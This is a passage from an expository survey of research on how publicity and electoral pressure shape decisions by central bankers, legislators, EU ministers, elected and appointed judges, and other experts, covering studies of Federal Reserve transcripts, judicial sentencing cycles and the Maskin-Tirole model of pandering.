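Both readings have weak points. Quoting figures may be a sign of preparation, but audiences also expect it of able economists, so some of it could be for show. Hansen and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the change had come in October 1990. They found a 47.5 per cent gap in the numbers quoted during the discussion of the economy, almost the same size as the gap for the real date, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Most of the other effects in this test were small or in the opposite direction. The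 evidence for conformity relies on an estimate of dissent based on the topics members talked about. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's direct record of who disagreed, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, reasoning that if a member's remarks contain more information, her colleagues should take up her subjects later. They scored members much as Google ranks web pages, so a member's score rises more when the colleagues who take up her subjects are themselves influential. After 1993, newcomers' influence on what the committee went on to discuss rose by 2 to 7 per cent relative to veterans', depending on the measure. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent. They conclude that discipline was at least as strong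 as conformity.

Their conclusion depends on whether this kind of influence really reflects information. The committee often discusses the same subjects at consecutive meetings, so a newcomer who sticks to the common agenda will seem to have predicted the next one, and conformity could raise the newcomer's influence score. This objection is weaker within a single meeting, where newcomers' opening remarks became less like everyone else's but matched the later discussion better. Hansen and colleagues also say the result alone doesn't mean that interest-rate decisions improved.

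Private meetings with Greenspan are unlikely to explain the difference between newcomers and veterans, because Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they dropped the governors from the data.

### A model of who was right

Speeches show only indirectly whether the committee chose well. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate the quality of its decisions from 5,570 recommendations at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before publication, governors disagreed with the chairman by at least a quarter of a percentage point 29 per cent of the time. Publication lowered the rate of disagreement by about 10 percentage points for governors and 4 for presidents.

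They then fitted a model in which each member has a bias towards higher or lower rates, evidence of a certain quality and some concern for reputation. They estimated how much members valued reputation from how their recommendations changed between secrecy and openness. By these estimates, members did distort their advice, and presidents were inclined to contradict public expectations. But the larger effect was that members suppressed their own biases to look competent and unbiased, which was useful because those biases were real. Openness made recommendations more accurate in recessions, less accurate in booms and more accurate overall.

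Nobody observes the right interest rate, so "accurate" means accurate according to the model. The model assumes that some members are experts who always recognise the state of the economy, and it sorts every meeting into one of two states. Iaryczower and colleagues also disagree with Hansen and colleagues about the mechanism. They doubt that extra effort matters much in a committee whose members have large staffs, and attribute the gain to restraint instead.

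Openness also made presidents respond more to conditions in their own regions. Under secrecy, local unemployment had no clear effect on their disagreement with the chairman. After 1993, a typical president had an estimated 29 per cent chance of disagreeing when unemployment in her region was 3 points below the national rate, and about zero chance when it was a little over 3 points above. This may be honest representation, since presidents are supposed to report on their regions, but it may equally be pandering to local boards and businesses. In the model, larger regional differences lead to more errors under openness, which is some reason for concern.

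The harm from withholding an objection depends on whether the objection could have changed the decision. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) finds that the chair's preferred change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have little effect. If so, conformity does harm mainly by depriving the chair of evidence before she makes up her mind.

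In the years Meade examined, starting in mid-1998, members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented in 17 per cent of official votes, more than twice the Fed's rate, so recorded votes don't in themselves produce unanimity. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts, after a delay, of the second day of the committee's meetings, when members read out prepared statements, but it keeps the first day, when they debate freely, off the record. Hansen and colleagues' results support this division, because it makes public only the part of the meeting that benefits from preparation.

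### Legislators and the people who select them

Central bankers mostly worry about what other experts think of them. Legislators have several audiences, and a published record may matter most to one other than the public.

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) ran an experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly, where delegates question ministers in televised sessions and the Communist Party controls who can stand for election. From a sample of 144 delegates, they chose some at random and had a popular online newspaper publish those delegates' questions and a scorecard of their performance. On average, this did not change the delegates' behaviour. But in provinces where more people used the internet and could read the coverage, the publicised delegates participated less and had worse prospects of re-election.

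Random selection makes the comparison between publicised and other delegates fair, but it can't show that internet access caused the difference between provinces, since connected provinces are also richer and more urban. Anderson's *Sunshine works*, a comment published by the World Bank, disputes the negative conclusion. If Malesky and colleagues are right, publicity made delegates cautious, without making them work harder or pander to voters. Their careers depended on the party's opinion of them, and their criticism embarrassed the party more when more people read it. Foreign donors had been promoting such publicity in authoritarian countries on the assumption that the press and campaign groups could do what voters do in democracies.

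A survey of 92 parliaments, published in 2010, found that 23 published no votes, 20 published all of them and 43 published a selection. The Swiss upper house, the Council of States, offers a test in a competitive democracy. It voted by a show of hands until 2014, when it switched to electronic voting and began to publish votes by name online. Before the switch, anyone who wanted to know how a member had voted had to watch videos of the session. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer did this to reconstruct the earlier votes for *Transparency in parliamentary voting* (2018).

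Both chambers hold a final vote on the same bills, and the lower house had voted electronically since 1994. Benesch and colleagues could therefore compare how members of the two chambers voted on those bills before and after the reform. The data covered 298 final votes and about 68,000 individual decisions between 2011 and 2015. After the reform, members of the upper house became less likely to depart from their party's line, relative to members of the lower house.

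Party discipline is the most likely explanation. Voters choose members of the Swiss Council of States to represent a canton, and a member who was pandering to her canton would sometimes have to defy her party. The record was evidently more useful to party leaders than to voters, because party leaders have the time and motive to read it. Members may still have been serving voters who chose them for their party label, so greater loyalty isn't in itself evidence of worse decisions. The study also can't show whether disagreement moved elsewhere, because at first the house published names only for votes on whole bills, final votes and a few others. It didn't publish them for most amendments, where a member might have more room to dissent. The *Standing Orders of the Council of States* (2003), as amended, now provide for a list of names after every vote.

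### Bargaining in front of an audience

Ministers represent their national governments in the Council of the European Union, which adopts most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. Each has to reach agreement with the others while convincing people at home that she fought for them. Since 2009 the Council has had to meet in public when it debates and votes on draft laws.

David Stasavage modelled this kind of problem in a 2007 article on public and private deliberation. As Swank and colleagues describe his argument, representatives who want to seem loyal to the people who sent them will posture in public by taking the positions those people like best. Suppose three ministers decide by majority whether to accept a deal that is equally likely to be good or bad for their countries. Half of all ministers are loyal, know whether the deal is good, and accept it only if it is. The other half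 are too eager for agreement and always accept.

If voters see only the outcome and the deal goes through, they will think each minister is 42 per cent likely to be loyal. A loyal minister who knows the deal is good can't raise that figure by refusing, because the other two will accept the deal anyway. When voters can see individual votes, they will think she is 44 per cent likely to be loyal if she accepts along with the others. If she alone refuses, they will be certain she is loyal, because eager ministers never refuse. She therefore has a strong reason to reject a deal she knows is good.

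Stasavage also argues that public bargaining can leave opinion more polarised than private bargaining would. In the private version, voters who hear that the ministers reached agreement should raise their estimate that the deal is good from 50 to 67 per cent. If loyal ministers always refuse in public, the deal passes only when at least two ministers are too eager. That has nothing to do with the deal's merits, so voters learn nothing about whether it is good, and people in different countries who began with opposite opinions will keep them. Secrecy also has drawbacks in this example, because eager ministers push through half of all bad deals and voters can't tell who was responsible.

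Evidence from the Council is much weaker than evidence from the Fed, because researchers have no accidental archive of its closed sessions to compare with the public ones. Ministers adopt most laws without a vote against, but diplomats settle most of the text in closed working groups beforehand, so public agreement could reflect either real consensus or disputes already settled in private. Swank and colleagues describe the same habit in the Netherlands, where politicians promise before elections to debate openly and then return to settling matters in advance.

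The American Constitutional Convention of 1787 kept its proceedings secret for reasons much like those Stasavage gives. Meade and Stasavage note that James Madison, who attended, later said publicity would have made delegates more reluctant to express their true opinions. He was defending a process he had helped to lead, so his testimony is better evidence of how delegates saw the danger than of what publicity would have done.

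### Courts that speak with one voice

Some courts publish each judge's vote and reasons, while others issue a single judgment and keep the votes secret. Meade reports a 2001 study by Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, which found that US Supreme Court justices in the late nineteenth century dissented in 9 per cent of published decisions but in 40 per cent of the votes they took in private conference.

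The gap resembles the one between speech and formal votes at the Fed. Many of these justices evidently joined a judgment they had first opposed, perhaps because they changed their minds on hearing the arguments or thought the law would be more settled if the court seemed united. Judges with life tenure also had little to fear from an unpopular vote. The figures therefore show a strong custom of public agreement, but they don't isolate the effect of publication because the court's practice didn't change.

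Secrecy can protect judges who need a government's approval to keep their jobs. Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union serve six-year terms that their governments can renew, and the court publishes neither votes nor dissents. A government can't easily punish a judge for a ruling if it doesn't know how she voted. The European Court of Human Rights publishes its judges' separate opinions, but they serve a single nine-year term, so a government can't deny them reappointment over an opinion it dislikes.

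## Elected officials and insulated officials

Prat's remedy for pandering was to hide the decision. Life tenure, or a single term like the one that protects judges at the European Court of Human Rights, keeps the decision public but removes the audience's power over the official's future.

An insulated official, who keeps her post whatever voters think of her decisions, has no reason to pander, but voters lose the benefits of discipline and sorting. Maskin and Tirole worked out when preventing pandering is worth that loss.

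### Three ways to make two decisions

In the model, an official must choose between two actions in each of two periods, with a new question in the second. Voters think the popular action is right with probability p, which is at least a half. Unlike the official in the camera case, every official knows which action is right, so voters doubt only her motives. With probability π she is congruent, meaning she prefers the right action, and otherwise she always prefers the wrong one.

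An official gets satisfaction from choosing the action she prefers, which Maskin and Tirole call her legacy, and she also enjoys being in office. They measure the pull of office by

δ = β(G + R) / G

where G is the value to her of getting her way, R is the value of the office's perks and prestige, and β is the discount she applies to the future. If G is 1, R is 0.5 and β is 0.8, then δ is 1.2, so a second term is worth 1.2 times as much to her as getting her way now.

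Suppose voters cannot learn before the election whether the first decision was right. Let p be 0.6, as in the camera case, and π be 0.7. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two:

| Who decides | First decision | Second decision | Total | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2p |
| An insulated official | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2π |
| An elected official, δ above 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | p + π |
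| An elected official, δ below 1 | 0.7 | 0.742 | 1.442 | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] |

If δ is above 1, an official who prefers the unpopular action gives it up to keep her job. Congruent and non-congruent officials both do this, so voters can't tell the two types apart. The first decision is the one a referendum would have produced, and the second is the one an insulated official would have made. The total under elections, 1.3, is the average of the totals under those two alternatives, 1.2 and 1.4, so elections can never beat the better of the two.

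If δ is below 1, no official panders. Officials choose the popular action 54 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, an official who chooses it is 78 per cent likely to be congruent, and one who chooses the unpopular action is 61 per cent likely to be. A newcomer is 70 per cent likely to be congruent, so voters keep officials who choose the popular action and replace those who don't. The first decision is no better than an insulated official's, so the whole gain of 0.042 comes from voters choosing whom to keep.

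This is a crude way to screen officials, because most of those who lose their jobs are congruent officials who rightly made an unpopular choice. Voters replace them only because a new official is slightly more likely to be congruent. If voters were more than about 75 per cent sure that the popular action was right, they would do better to decide for themselves.

In principle, voters could deter pandering and still screen officials. If δ is 1.2 and voters gave officials who made the popular choice a five-in-six chance of re-election, officials would gain nothing by pandering, and the total would be 1.435. But voters can't commit to such a lottery, just as they can't commit to ignoring what they learn about an official from her decision.

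Maskin and Tirole expect less pandering on momentous decisions, such as whether to go to war, because an official cares more about getting those right. If G doubled for one decision, δ would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and she would follow her own judgement. They conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions. They assume that an official loses her job over any unpopular choice, however minor. In practice, she is much more likely to lose it over an unpopular war than over an unpopular rule about cameras, so the temptation to pander may also grow with the importance of the decision.

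### When voters find out in time

Elections do much better if voters may learn the result before they vote. Maskin and Tirole call the probability of this q. With δ at 1.2, the totals become:

| Chance that voters learn the result | First decision | Second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 50 per cent | 0.76 | 0.784 | 1.544 |
| 90 per cent | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

When voters are 90 per cent likely to find out whether the action was right, even an official who wants the wrong action chooses the right one. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", because she is trying to please voters who will later know the facts. Discipline is perfect, but there is no sorting, since all officials behave alike and voters cannot tell them apart. At 50 per cent, congruent officials always choose the right action and the others sometimes do, so elections provide some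 discipline and some sorting. An insulated official would score 1.4 in every row.

A small chance of discovery, q, can be enough to rule out universal pandering, which is possible only if δ(1 − 2q) is at least 1. With δ at 1.2, universal pandering disappears once q exceeds about 8 per cent. If a second term were worth three times as much to an official as getting her way (δ = 3), q would have to exceed a third.

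Maskin and Tirole use this to explain why governments create independent auditors, such as the US General Accounting Office, to report on elected officials. An auditor raises q. She should not face elections herself, because she might pander too, but the officials she audits should, because otherwise her findings would have no effect on them. The benefit depends on voters using the reports well. Maskin and Tirole also assume that officials are never mistaken, so their model leaves out the problem Fox and Van Weelden describe, in which an official becomes less cautious than the public would want because voters will learn whether she was right.

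### Investigation, tenure and discretion

So far officials have known the right answer without effort. Suppose instead that finding it takes effort, measured on a scale where getting her way is worth 1 to the official. Suppose also that the office has no perks and that she discounts the next term by a fifth. Without investigating, she can choose the popular action and be right 60 per cent of the time, so an insulated official will investigate if the effort is no more than 0.4. By Maskin and Tirole's condition, a congruent politician will investigate only if the effort is no more than about 0.12, because there is a 40 per cent chance that she will learn that the unpopular action is right, and she would lose her job by taking it.

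A politician has a reason to pay for opinion polls, which an insulated official would ignore. Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges or appointed civil servants should make highly technical decisions. Newcomers at the Federal Reserve seem to have prepared harder once outsiders could read what they said, but their audience included economists who could recognise good preparation.

If officials are not elected, someone still has to decide how long they should serve. In the two-period example in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, a set of lecture slides (Maskin, 2010), voters get the same average result, 1.4, whether one judge serves both periods or two judges serve one each. But a single judge has a 30 per cent chance of getting both decisions wrong, compared with 9 per cent for two judges. Voters who fear a run of bad decisions should therefore prefer shorter terms, although each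 newcomer has to learn the job. With more than two periods, Maskin and Tirole find some merit in a compromise, in which an official serves securely for a while and then has to win renewal.

The model also gives a reason to allow insulated officials less discretion than elected ones. Suppose a law could require an official to keep the status quo, which has a known value between 0 (a wrong decision) and 1 (a right one). Voters should let an insulated official depart from it only if its value is below 0.7. The limit rises to 0.721 for an elected official who doesn't pander, because her choices also help voters decide whether to keep her. This fits the practice of letting legislatures pass almost any law while requiring courts to wait for cases and follow existing law.

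### Majorities and minorities

Voters in the basic model all want the same thing. Maskin and Tirole then consider a majority that knows an action is good for it and a minority that knows the action is bad for it. With probability x, the harm to the minority is small and the action benefits society as a whole. Otherwise, the harm outweighs the benefit. Some officials side with the majority, some with the minority, and some weigh both groups' interests fairly.

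Suppose the action brings society a net gain of 1 when the majority should prevail and a net loss of 2 when it should not. Half of officials side with the majority, a quarter with the minority, and a quarter are fair. If nobody panders, the total benefit over two periods is:

| Chance that the majority should prevail | Referendum | Insulated official | Elected official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | −1.00 | **−0.25** | −0.36 |
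| 80 per cent | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.88** |
| 95 per cent | **1.70** | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In a referendum the majority always wins. An insulated official may overrule the majority, either because she is fair or because she favours the minority. Elections gradually remove officials who favour the minority, which is useful when the majority is usually right. But they also remove fair officials who have protected the minority when it deserved it. If officials pander, elections again give the average of the other two columns, so they are never the best choice.

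Maskin and Tirole suggest that the US Constitution is a way to tell these cases apart. If a decision involves a constitutional guarantee, this is a sign that a minority may be at risk, so federal judges with life tenure make the decision. Otherwise, elected officials make it.

### Judges who face voters

American state courts give researchers an unusual chance to test these ideas because similar judges apply similar laws under different systems. Gordon (2024) reports that there are about 10,000 state judges and that 87 per cent of them face voters at some point. Some run against opponents, with or without party labels on the ballot. Others face a retention election, in which voters decide only whether to keep them.

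The Equal Justice Initiative, in *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds*, reports that courts reversed 11 per cent of death sentences in 15 states that elect their judges and 26 per cent in seven states that appoint them. But most states that appoint judges are in the east, while most southern and midwestern states elect them, so the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

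Even if the system did cause the difference, elections may put different people on the bench (a selection effect) or make the same people behave differently (an incentive effect). Only the incentive effect could be pandering. A 2008 study by Paul Brace and Brent Boyea found a selection effect, according to a summary by the Death Penalty Information Center (2025). The study found that in states that elect their supreme courts, strong public support for the death penalty produced more conservative judges, who then upheld more death sentences.

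Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, isolated the effect of electoral incentives by following judges as their elections approached. They examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in 1990s Pennsylvania, where trial judges face a retention election every ten years. Judges about to face voters gave sentences about three months longer than judges who had just won a term, when the median sentence was about 12 months. Huber and Gordon attribute a total of 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to approaching elections.

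The lower total comes from comparing each judge only with herself, which rules out differences between elected judges as an explanation. A local crime wave or an ambitious prosecutor is also an unlikely explanation, because judges in the same county face election at different times, and either would affect those near an election and those far from one alike. Huber and Gordon also controlled for the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record.

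Even the harshest judges in the data became harsher before an election. One explanation is that voters are more likely to hear about lenient sentences. A newspaper may report that a man released early has committed another crime, but an overlong sentence rarely makes news. Victims' groups and police unions also have reasons to publicise lenient sentences. So a judge has more to fear from seeming too lenient than too harsh, whatever her own views.

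Voters might not want these longer sentences if they knew more. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a case wanted a harsher sentence, but far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought it too lenient. Still, we can't tell from the Pennsylvania records which sentences were right. Judges may have been too harsh before elections or too lenient after them. Gordon points out that anyone who thinks they were too lenient could argue for more frequent elections.

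Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, argue that judges try to correct their existing reputations, so lenient judges become harsher before an election and strict ones more lenient. Like Huber and Gordon, they used Pennsylvania data, but their evidence for this pattern is hard to reconcile with Huber and Gordon's finding about the harshest judges.

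The effect may also be less common than these studies suggest. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, analysed records of the most serious crimes from ten states. They confirmed that sentences lengthened before elections in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, where earlier researchers had found the pattern. They found no clear evidence of it in the other six states that elect judges, or in Virginia, which doesn't elect them.

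The effect was strongest where judicial elections attracted more donors and challengers, and the formal rules mattered less. Nine states with elections are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern is consistent with judges responding to their actual risk of losing. Dippel and Poyker think researchers probably studied certain states first because those states had digitised their records, perhaps after voters there had grown suspicious of their judges.

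Sudden changes in the risk of removal provide another test. In a California study that Gordon describes, judges increased their sentences by about 30 per cent on average after campaigners announced an attempt to recall another judge over a sentence that many people thought too lenient. The same judges were on the bench before and after the announcement, so selection can't explain the increase.

### One state, two systems

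Researchers can compare the two systems within Kansas, because some of its districts elect trial judges in contests between parties and others appoint them and then hold retention elections. Gordon describes a 2007 study he wrote with Huber that matched similar cases from similar districts. Judges who had to run against opponents gave harsher sentences, and became harsher as elections approached. At the beginning of their terms, they differed little from judges in the other districts. If the two systems had mainly selected different kinds of people, the difference should have been there from the start.

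Lim (2013), in *Preferences and Incentives of Appointed and Elected Public Officials*, also studied Kansas and did find a selection effect. According to Rosado's (2014) presentation of the study, the data covered 17 districts that appoint judges and 14 that elect them. Lim used judges' sentences, election results and decisions to leave the bench to estimate each judge's own preferences and how far the wish for re-election moved the judge away from them. Elected judges' sentences varied much more and followed the politics of their districts. Appointed judges were more alike and more often preferred standard sentences.

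So appointment seems to work mainly by selecting people with similar, moderate views, whereas elections select less carefully and then put pressure on the winners. This complicates Maskin and Tirole's comparison, which assumes that elected and insulated officials come from the same pool. If appointment raises π as well as removing pressure, the case for it is stronger. But a governor's idea of a good judge may differ from that of a district's voters.

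Lim also estimates that the prestige and other non-financial rewards of a seat on the bench were worth roughly $175,000 to a judge, compared with pay of about $200,000. Because judges value the office itself, voters have strong influence over them whatever their salaries. For a less prestigious post, such as a seat on a school board, higher pay would make officials more responsive to voters. Worry about re-election also makes the job less attractive, so judges with good alternatives are more likely to leave.

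In liberal districts, however, voters were most likely to keep lenient judges. Gordon reports a similar pattern in North Carolina, which until 1996 elected trial judges statewide and rotated them between districts. Once each judge answered to a single district, judges became relatively lenient in liberal districts and harsher in conservative ones. *Electoral Connection in Court*, a study of judges whose constituencies narrowed in this way, finds that conservative judges who responded least to their new voters tended to leave office sooner.

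Longer sentences before elections are discipline if judges ought to reflect local opinion, but distortion if the same crime should bring the same sentence everywhere. The argument for equal treatment is strongest when only defendants of one race receive the longer sentences. Gordon cites a Kansas study in which sentences rose before elections only for black defendants. Dippel and Poyker did not find a consistent racial pattern across their states, and *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (Harvey and Yntiso, 2021) calls for more attention to selection effects in this research.

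### Death sentences and party labels

State supreme courts must review every death sentence, so the judges cannot avoid controversial cases. *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly, 2014) covers 12,777 individual votes in 2,078 appeals from 1980 to 2006. Some states changed how they selected judges during this period, which made it possible to compare how the same judges voted before and after the change.

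They found the strongest pressure in elections without party labels, where many reformers expected the least. When a state switched to these from elections with party labels, a typical judge became about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence if a bare majority of the public supported the death penalty. Retention elections had a similar but smaller and less certain effect. Since the same judges voted before and after the switch, the change in their votes must come from their incentives or from something else that happened at about the same time.

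Canes-Wrone and colleagues attribute this to what voters know. If a ballot shows that a judge is a Democrat, Democratic voters may support her even after seeing an advertisement attacking one of her decisions. Without the label, the advertisement may be all they know about her. The voters in the camera case are in a similar position, since they judge an official by a single decision.

The pattern appeared only after 1986. That year, three justices of the California Supreme Court, including Chief Justice Rose Bird, lost a retention election after an interest group campaigned against their votes on the death penalty. Earlier judges had faced the same kinds of elections, but few voters had paid attention. Elections therefore cause little pandering until someone makes officials' choices visible to voters.

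Judges who ran with party labels still followed public opinion, but in a different way. When 60 per cent of the public supported the death penalty, they were only slightly more likely than not to uphold a death sentence, but that probability rose steeply as support grew. Judges who depended on a legislature or governor for reappointment behaved in much the same way. So appointment by politicians doesn't insulate judges from public opinion if the same politicians later decide whether to keep them.

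The study has two limits as evidence of pandering. A majority supported the death penalty in every state and year in which a case arose, so the study can't show whether judges would yield as readily to a lenient public. Upholding a death sentence may also be legally correct. A judge who becomes more likely to do so because the ballot has changed is responding to something other than the law, but we can't tell whether her old or new votes were better.

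### What insulated officials do with their freedom

In the model, voters can do nothing about an insulated official who wants the wrong things. With π at 0.7, three in ten insulated officials make the wrong choice every time. Elections would at least remove some of them, and if voters learned the results of decisions quickly enough, fear of losing office would make all of them choose correctly.

It can be hard to tell which kind of judge is serving the public. Besley and Payne (2003), in *Judicial Accountability and Economic Policy Outcomes*, counted the employment discrimination charges that workers filed in 48 American states between 1973 and 2000. States that appointed their judges had fewer charges. The difference seemed to come from whether judges had to face re-election rather than how they first got the job, which suggests that incentives explain it. States where judges served for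 life had even fewer charges.

Besley and Payne think judges who face re-election give more weight to employees' interests, and that workers file more claims when they expect a better hearing. They accept that insulated judges might be protecting employers from unfair claims or allowing discrimination to continue.

The number of charges is also an indirect measure of judges' decisions, since most claims never reach a court. Only three states, all in New England, gave judges life terms. Besley and Payne tried to account for other differences between states by using related institutions, such as referendums and elected utility regulators, to predict how states chose judges. But states that elect their regulators may also have different politics that affect discrimination claims directly.

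Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that households pay less for electricity in states that elect their regulators. Prices alone can't show whether elected regulators are standing up to companies that would otherwise capture them, or keeping prices popular at the expense of investment that voters won't miss until years later.

Freedom from voters may also leave officials dependent on someone else. Besley and Payne distinguish independence from the government, from public opinion and from organised interests such as big business, and a system can strengthen one while weakening another. They cite a 1996 study by Henning Bohn and Robert Inman, in which constitutional limits on states' budget deficits seemed to work where voters elected the court that enforced them, but not where politicians appointed it. An elected judge may find it easier to rule against the governor, because the governor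 has no say over the judge's job.

Some evidence suggests that insulated judges use their freedom well. According to PsyPost's *Researchers find appointed justices outperform elected counterparts* (2013), a Princeton study of almost 6,000 state supreme court rulings from 1995 to 1998 concluded that appointed justices generally had better information, changed their minds more readily and made fewer errors. This fits Maskin and Tirole's argument that insulated officials have more reason to investigate. But which rulings count as errors depends on the researchers' model, as do the estimates of accuracy at the Federal Reserve.

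Voters also seem to have little ability to screen judges. *Elections and the Quality of Public Officials*, a study of 39 states from 1990 to 2010, found that people vote largely by party when judges run with party labels, although Democratic and Republican judges show only small and inconsistent differences in sentencing. Voters therefore learn little from a judge's party about how she will sentence. If they also learn little from her decisions, elections will provide less sorting, which is their only benefit when results are slow to appear.

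Gordon thinks the case against electing judges is strongest for trial courts, where the law is usually clear and biased sentencing is a serious danger. He finds the case for elections more persuasive for supreme courts, because they more often have to decide what an unclear law means for everyone. Maskin and Tirole's model only partly supports this view, because supreme courts also hear the cases in which a majority threatens a minority's rights, and the model implies that voters should have the least influence over those decisions.

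## Publishing reasons, and publishing late

Courts publish reasons as well as rulings, and the public often expects the same of doctors, regulators and officials who give out grants. Someone who has to explain her decision may choose whatever is easiest to explain. But reasons that come out years later can't hurt her in the next election.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that Britain was holding its professionals to account in ways that damaged their work. The government judged schools and hospitals by measures that were easy to check. A hospital that could shorten its waiting list fastest by concentrating on certain procedures had a reason to do so, even if other patients needed treatment more.

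Elsewhere in the lectures she argued that openness makes people less honest. Those who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth", and head teachers and employers may write reports and references too bland to be useful. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, turns these remarks into an argument about experts:

1. Openness to the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
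2. Non-experts can't assess many of the reasons on which experts act.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

O'Neill expected the damage to be limited to what experts say, but Nguyen thinks it can extend to what they do and how they judge. For example, an experienced paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill without being able to explain exactly how she knows. Suppose her hospital makes her choose a reason from an approved list whenever she admits a baby. She may admit the baby and tick a symptom that played no part in her decision. The record is then false, but the baby gets the right care. If inspectors can check the symptoms, she may admit only babies who have one of them and turn away others who are ill. Eventually she may look only for the listed symptoms and stop using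 her own judgement. Nguyen calls these three effects deception, limitation and guidance.

The doctor's behavior differs somewhat from the official's pandering in the camera case, where voters had an opinion about the right choice. The doctor may change her decision even if nobody outside the hospital has an opinion about the baby. She distorts it because outsiders can't follow it, unlike Prat's fund manager, whose clients understood her decision perfectly and who distorted it because of what it implied about her ability.

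Nguyen's evidence comes mostly from histories of public bodies. When members of Congress suspected the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American artists, of mishandling money, they pointed to the poor box-office returns of plays it supported. The endowment could have answered that the plays were daring or original, but a sceptic couldn't have told that answer from an excuse. For over a century, the US Army Corps of Engineers chose projects by weighing many kinds of value. It turned to cost-benefit analysis, which expresses everything in money, after members of Congress accused it of favouring particular states. Nguyen also cites a study of American law schools. At first, administrators weighed a magazine's rankings against their other aims, but within a decade most had made the rankings their main goal.

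These cases show experts adopting measures that outsiders understand, but they are weaker evidence that decisions got worse. Congress may have been right to suspect the engineers, and a cost-benefit analysis may be better than a judgement that nobody can check. Many of the cases also involve published scores, which Nguyen considers the most intrusive form of openness. Requiring experts to give reasons in their own words might do less harm.

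The second step of the argument doesn't hold in every field. Anyone can see whether a bridge has fallen down, so the public can judge engineers without following their reasoning. In other fields, the experts lack some of the knowledge that matters. For example, developers of software that predicts reoffending must decide whether to use data on defendants' social and economic status. Such data make the predictions more accurate but can lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Nguyen sees little reason to think programmers are experts on fairness, and finds openness easier to justify in such cases.

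Outsiders may also understand a reason without recognising how strong it is. Nguyen describes a university support programme for LGBTQ+ students whose staff, mostly members of that community or allies, wanted to set up spaces for those students only. The administrators who had to approve the plan understood the staff's argument, but gave it much less weight than the objection that the spaces would be discriminatory. Nguyen argues that people who hadn't lived with harassment couldn't fully appreciate why the spaces mattered. The administrators might reply that their objection was just as serious, and the staff's experience doesn't settle that disagreement.

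### When distrust is deserved

Defenders of openness can reply that experts often deserve suspicion. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that, in making laws, "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch". Nguyen accepts much of this reply. An arts administrator who funds an unknown artist may have spotted a rare talent or may be helping a friend from art school, and an outsider can't tell which. Philosophy departments once hired largely on an intuitive sense of who was good at philosophy, which helped white men keep their dominance of the subject. Simple counts exposed the bias. If departments had been free to rely on reasons they couldn't explain, they could have continued to protect their prejudices as well as their skill.

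Nguyen proposes checking experts' records occasionally for serious corruption or bias, and otherwise leaving them alone. Prat's result on partial observation supports a similar policy for a different reason, since a small chance that clients will see a manager's holdings need not distort her choices if they usually see her results.

O'Neill suggested judging the new forms of accountability by whether they restored trust, and noted that people reported more mistrust as the new rules spread. But reported mistrust is a weak test by her own argument. She points out in the same lectures that people who say they don't trust hospital consultants still want operations, so what they tell pollsters may reveal little about whom they trust.

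### Frank advice

Governments give a different reason for keeping internal advice secret. If her memo will be published, an adviser who thinks the minister's favourite plan will fail may leave out the warning because newspaper readers would understand her reasons.

The US Supreme Court accepted this argument about candour in *United States v. Nixon*, when it defended the confidentiality of presidential discussions. But it ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes for a criminal trial, and doubted that such rare disclosures would make advisers less frank. Britain's open-government code of the 1990s let officials withhold internal advice only if publishing it would harm "the frankness and candour of future discussions". Prat cites a 2001 paper by Maurice Frankel, which reported that more than thirty countries had open-government codes and that all of them allowed some secrecy while officials were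 still deciding.

There is little direct evidence that officials write less frankly when they expect others to read their papers, partly because an unwritten warning leaves no trace. Much of the case that they do rests on opinion. Lord Acton, the Victorian historian, saw a "great enmity between the truth of history and reasons of state". According to the National Archives' *Disclosure documentary release and candour in government*, modern historians have generally agreed with him. But Acton was describing officials' wish to keep their records closed, which doesn't show that they would write differently if the records were open.

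The best measurements concern speech. Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee objected to the chairman's proposals less often once they knew about the transcripts, and students in the Zurich experiment became less willing to admit how little they knew. Both findings suggest that people are less candid in front of an audience, but they don't show how much worse written advice becomes or how often a withheld warning would have changed a decision.

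An exemption for advice also protects corrupt advice. A memo that recommends a contractor because he is the minister's friend is advice given before a decision, so the exemption covers it just as it covers a frank warning. If the officials who wrote the memo also decide whether the exemption applies, they are unlikely to release it.

### Publishing after the event

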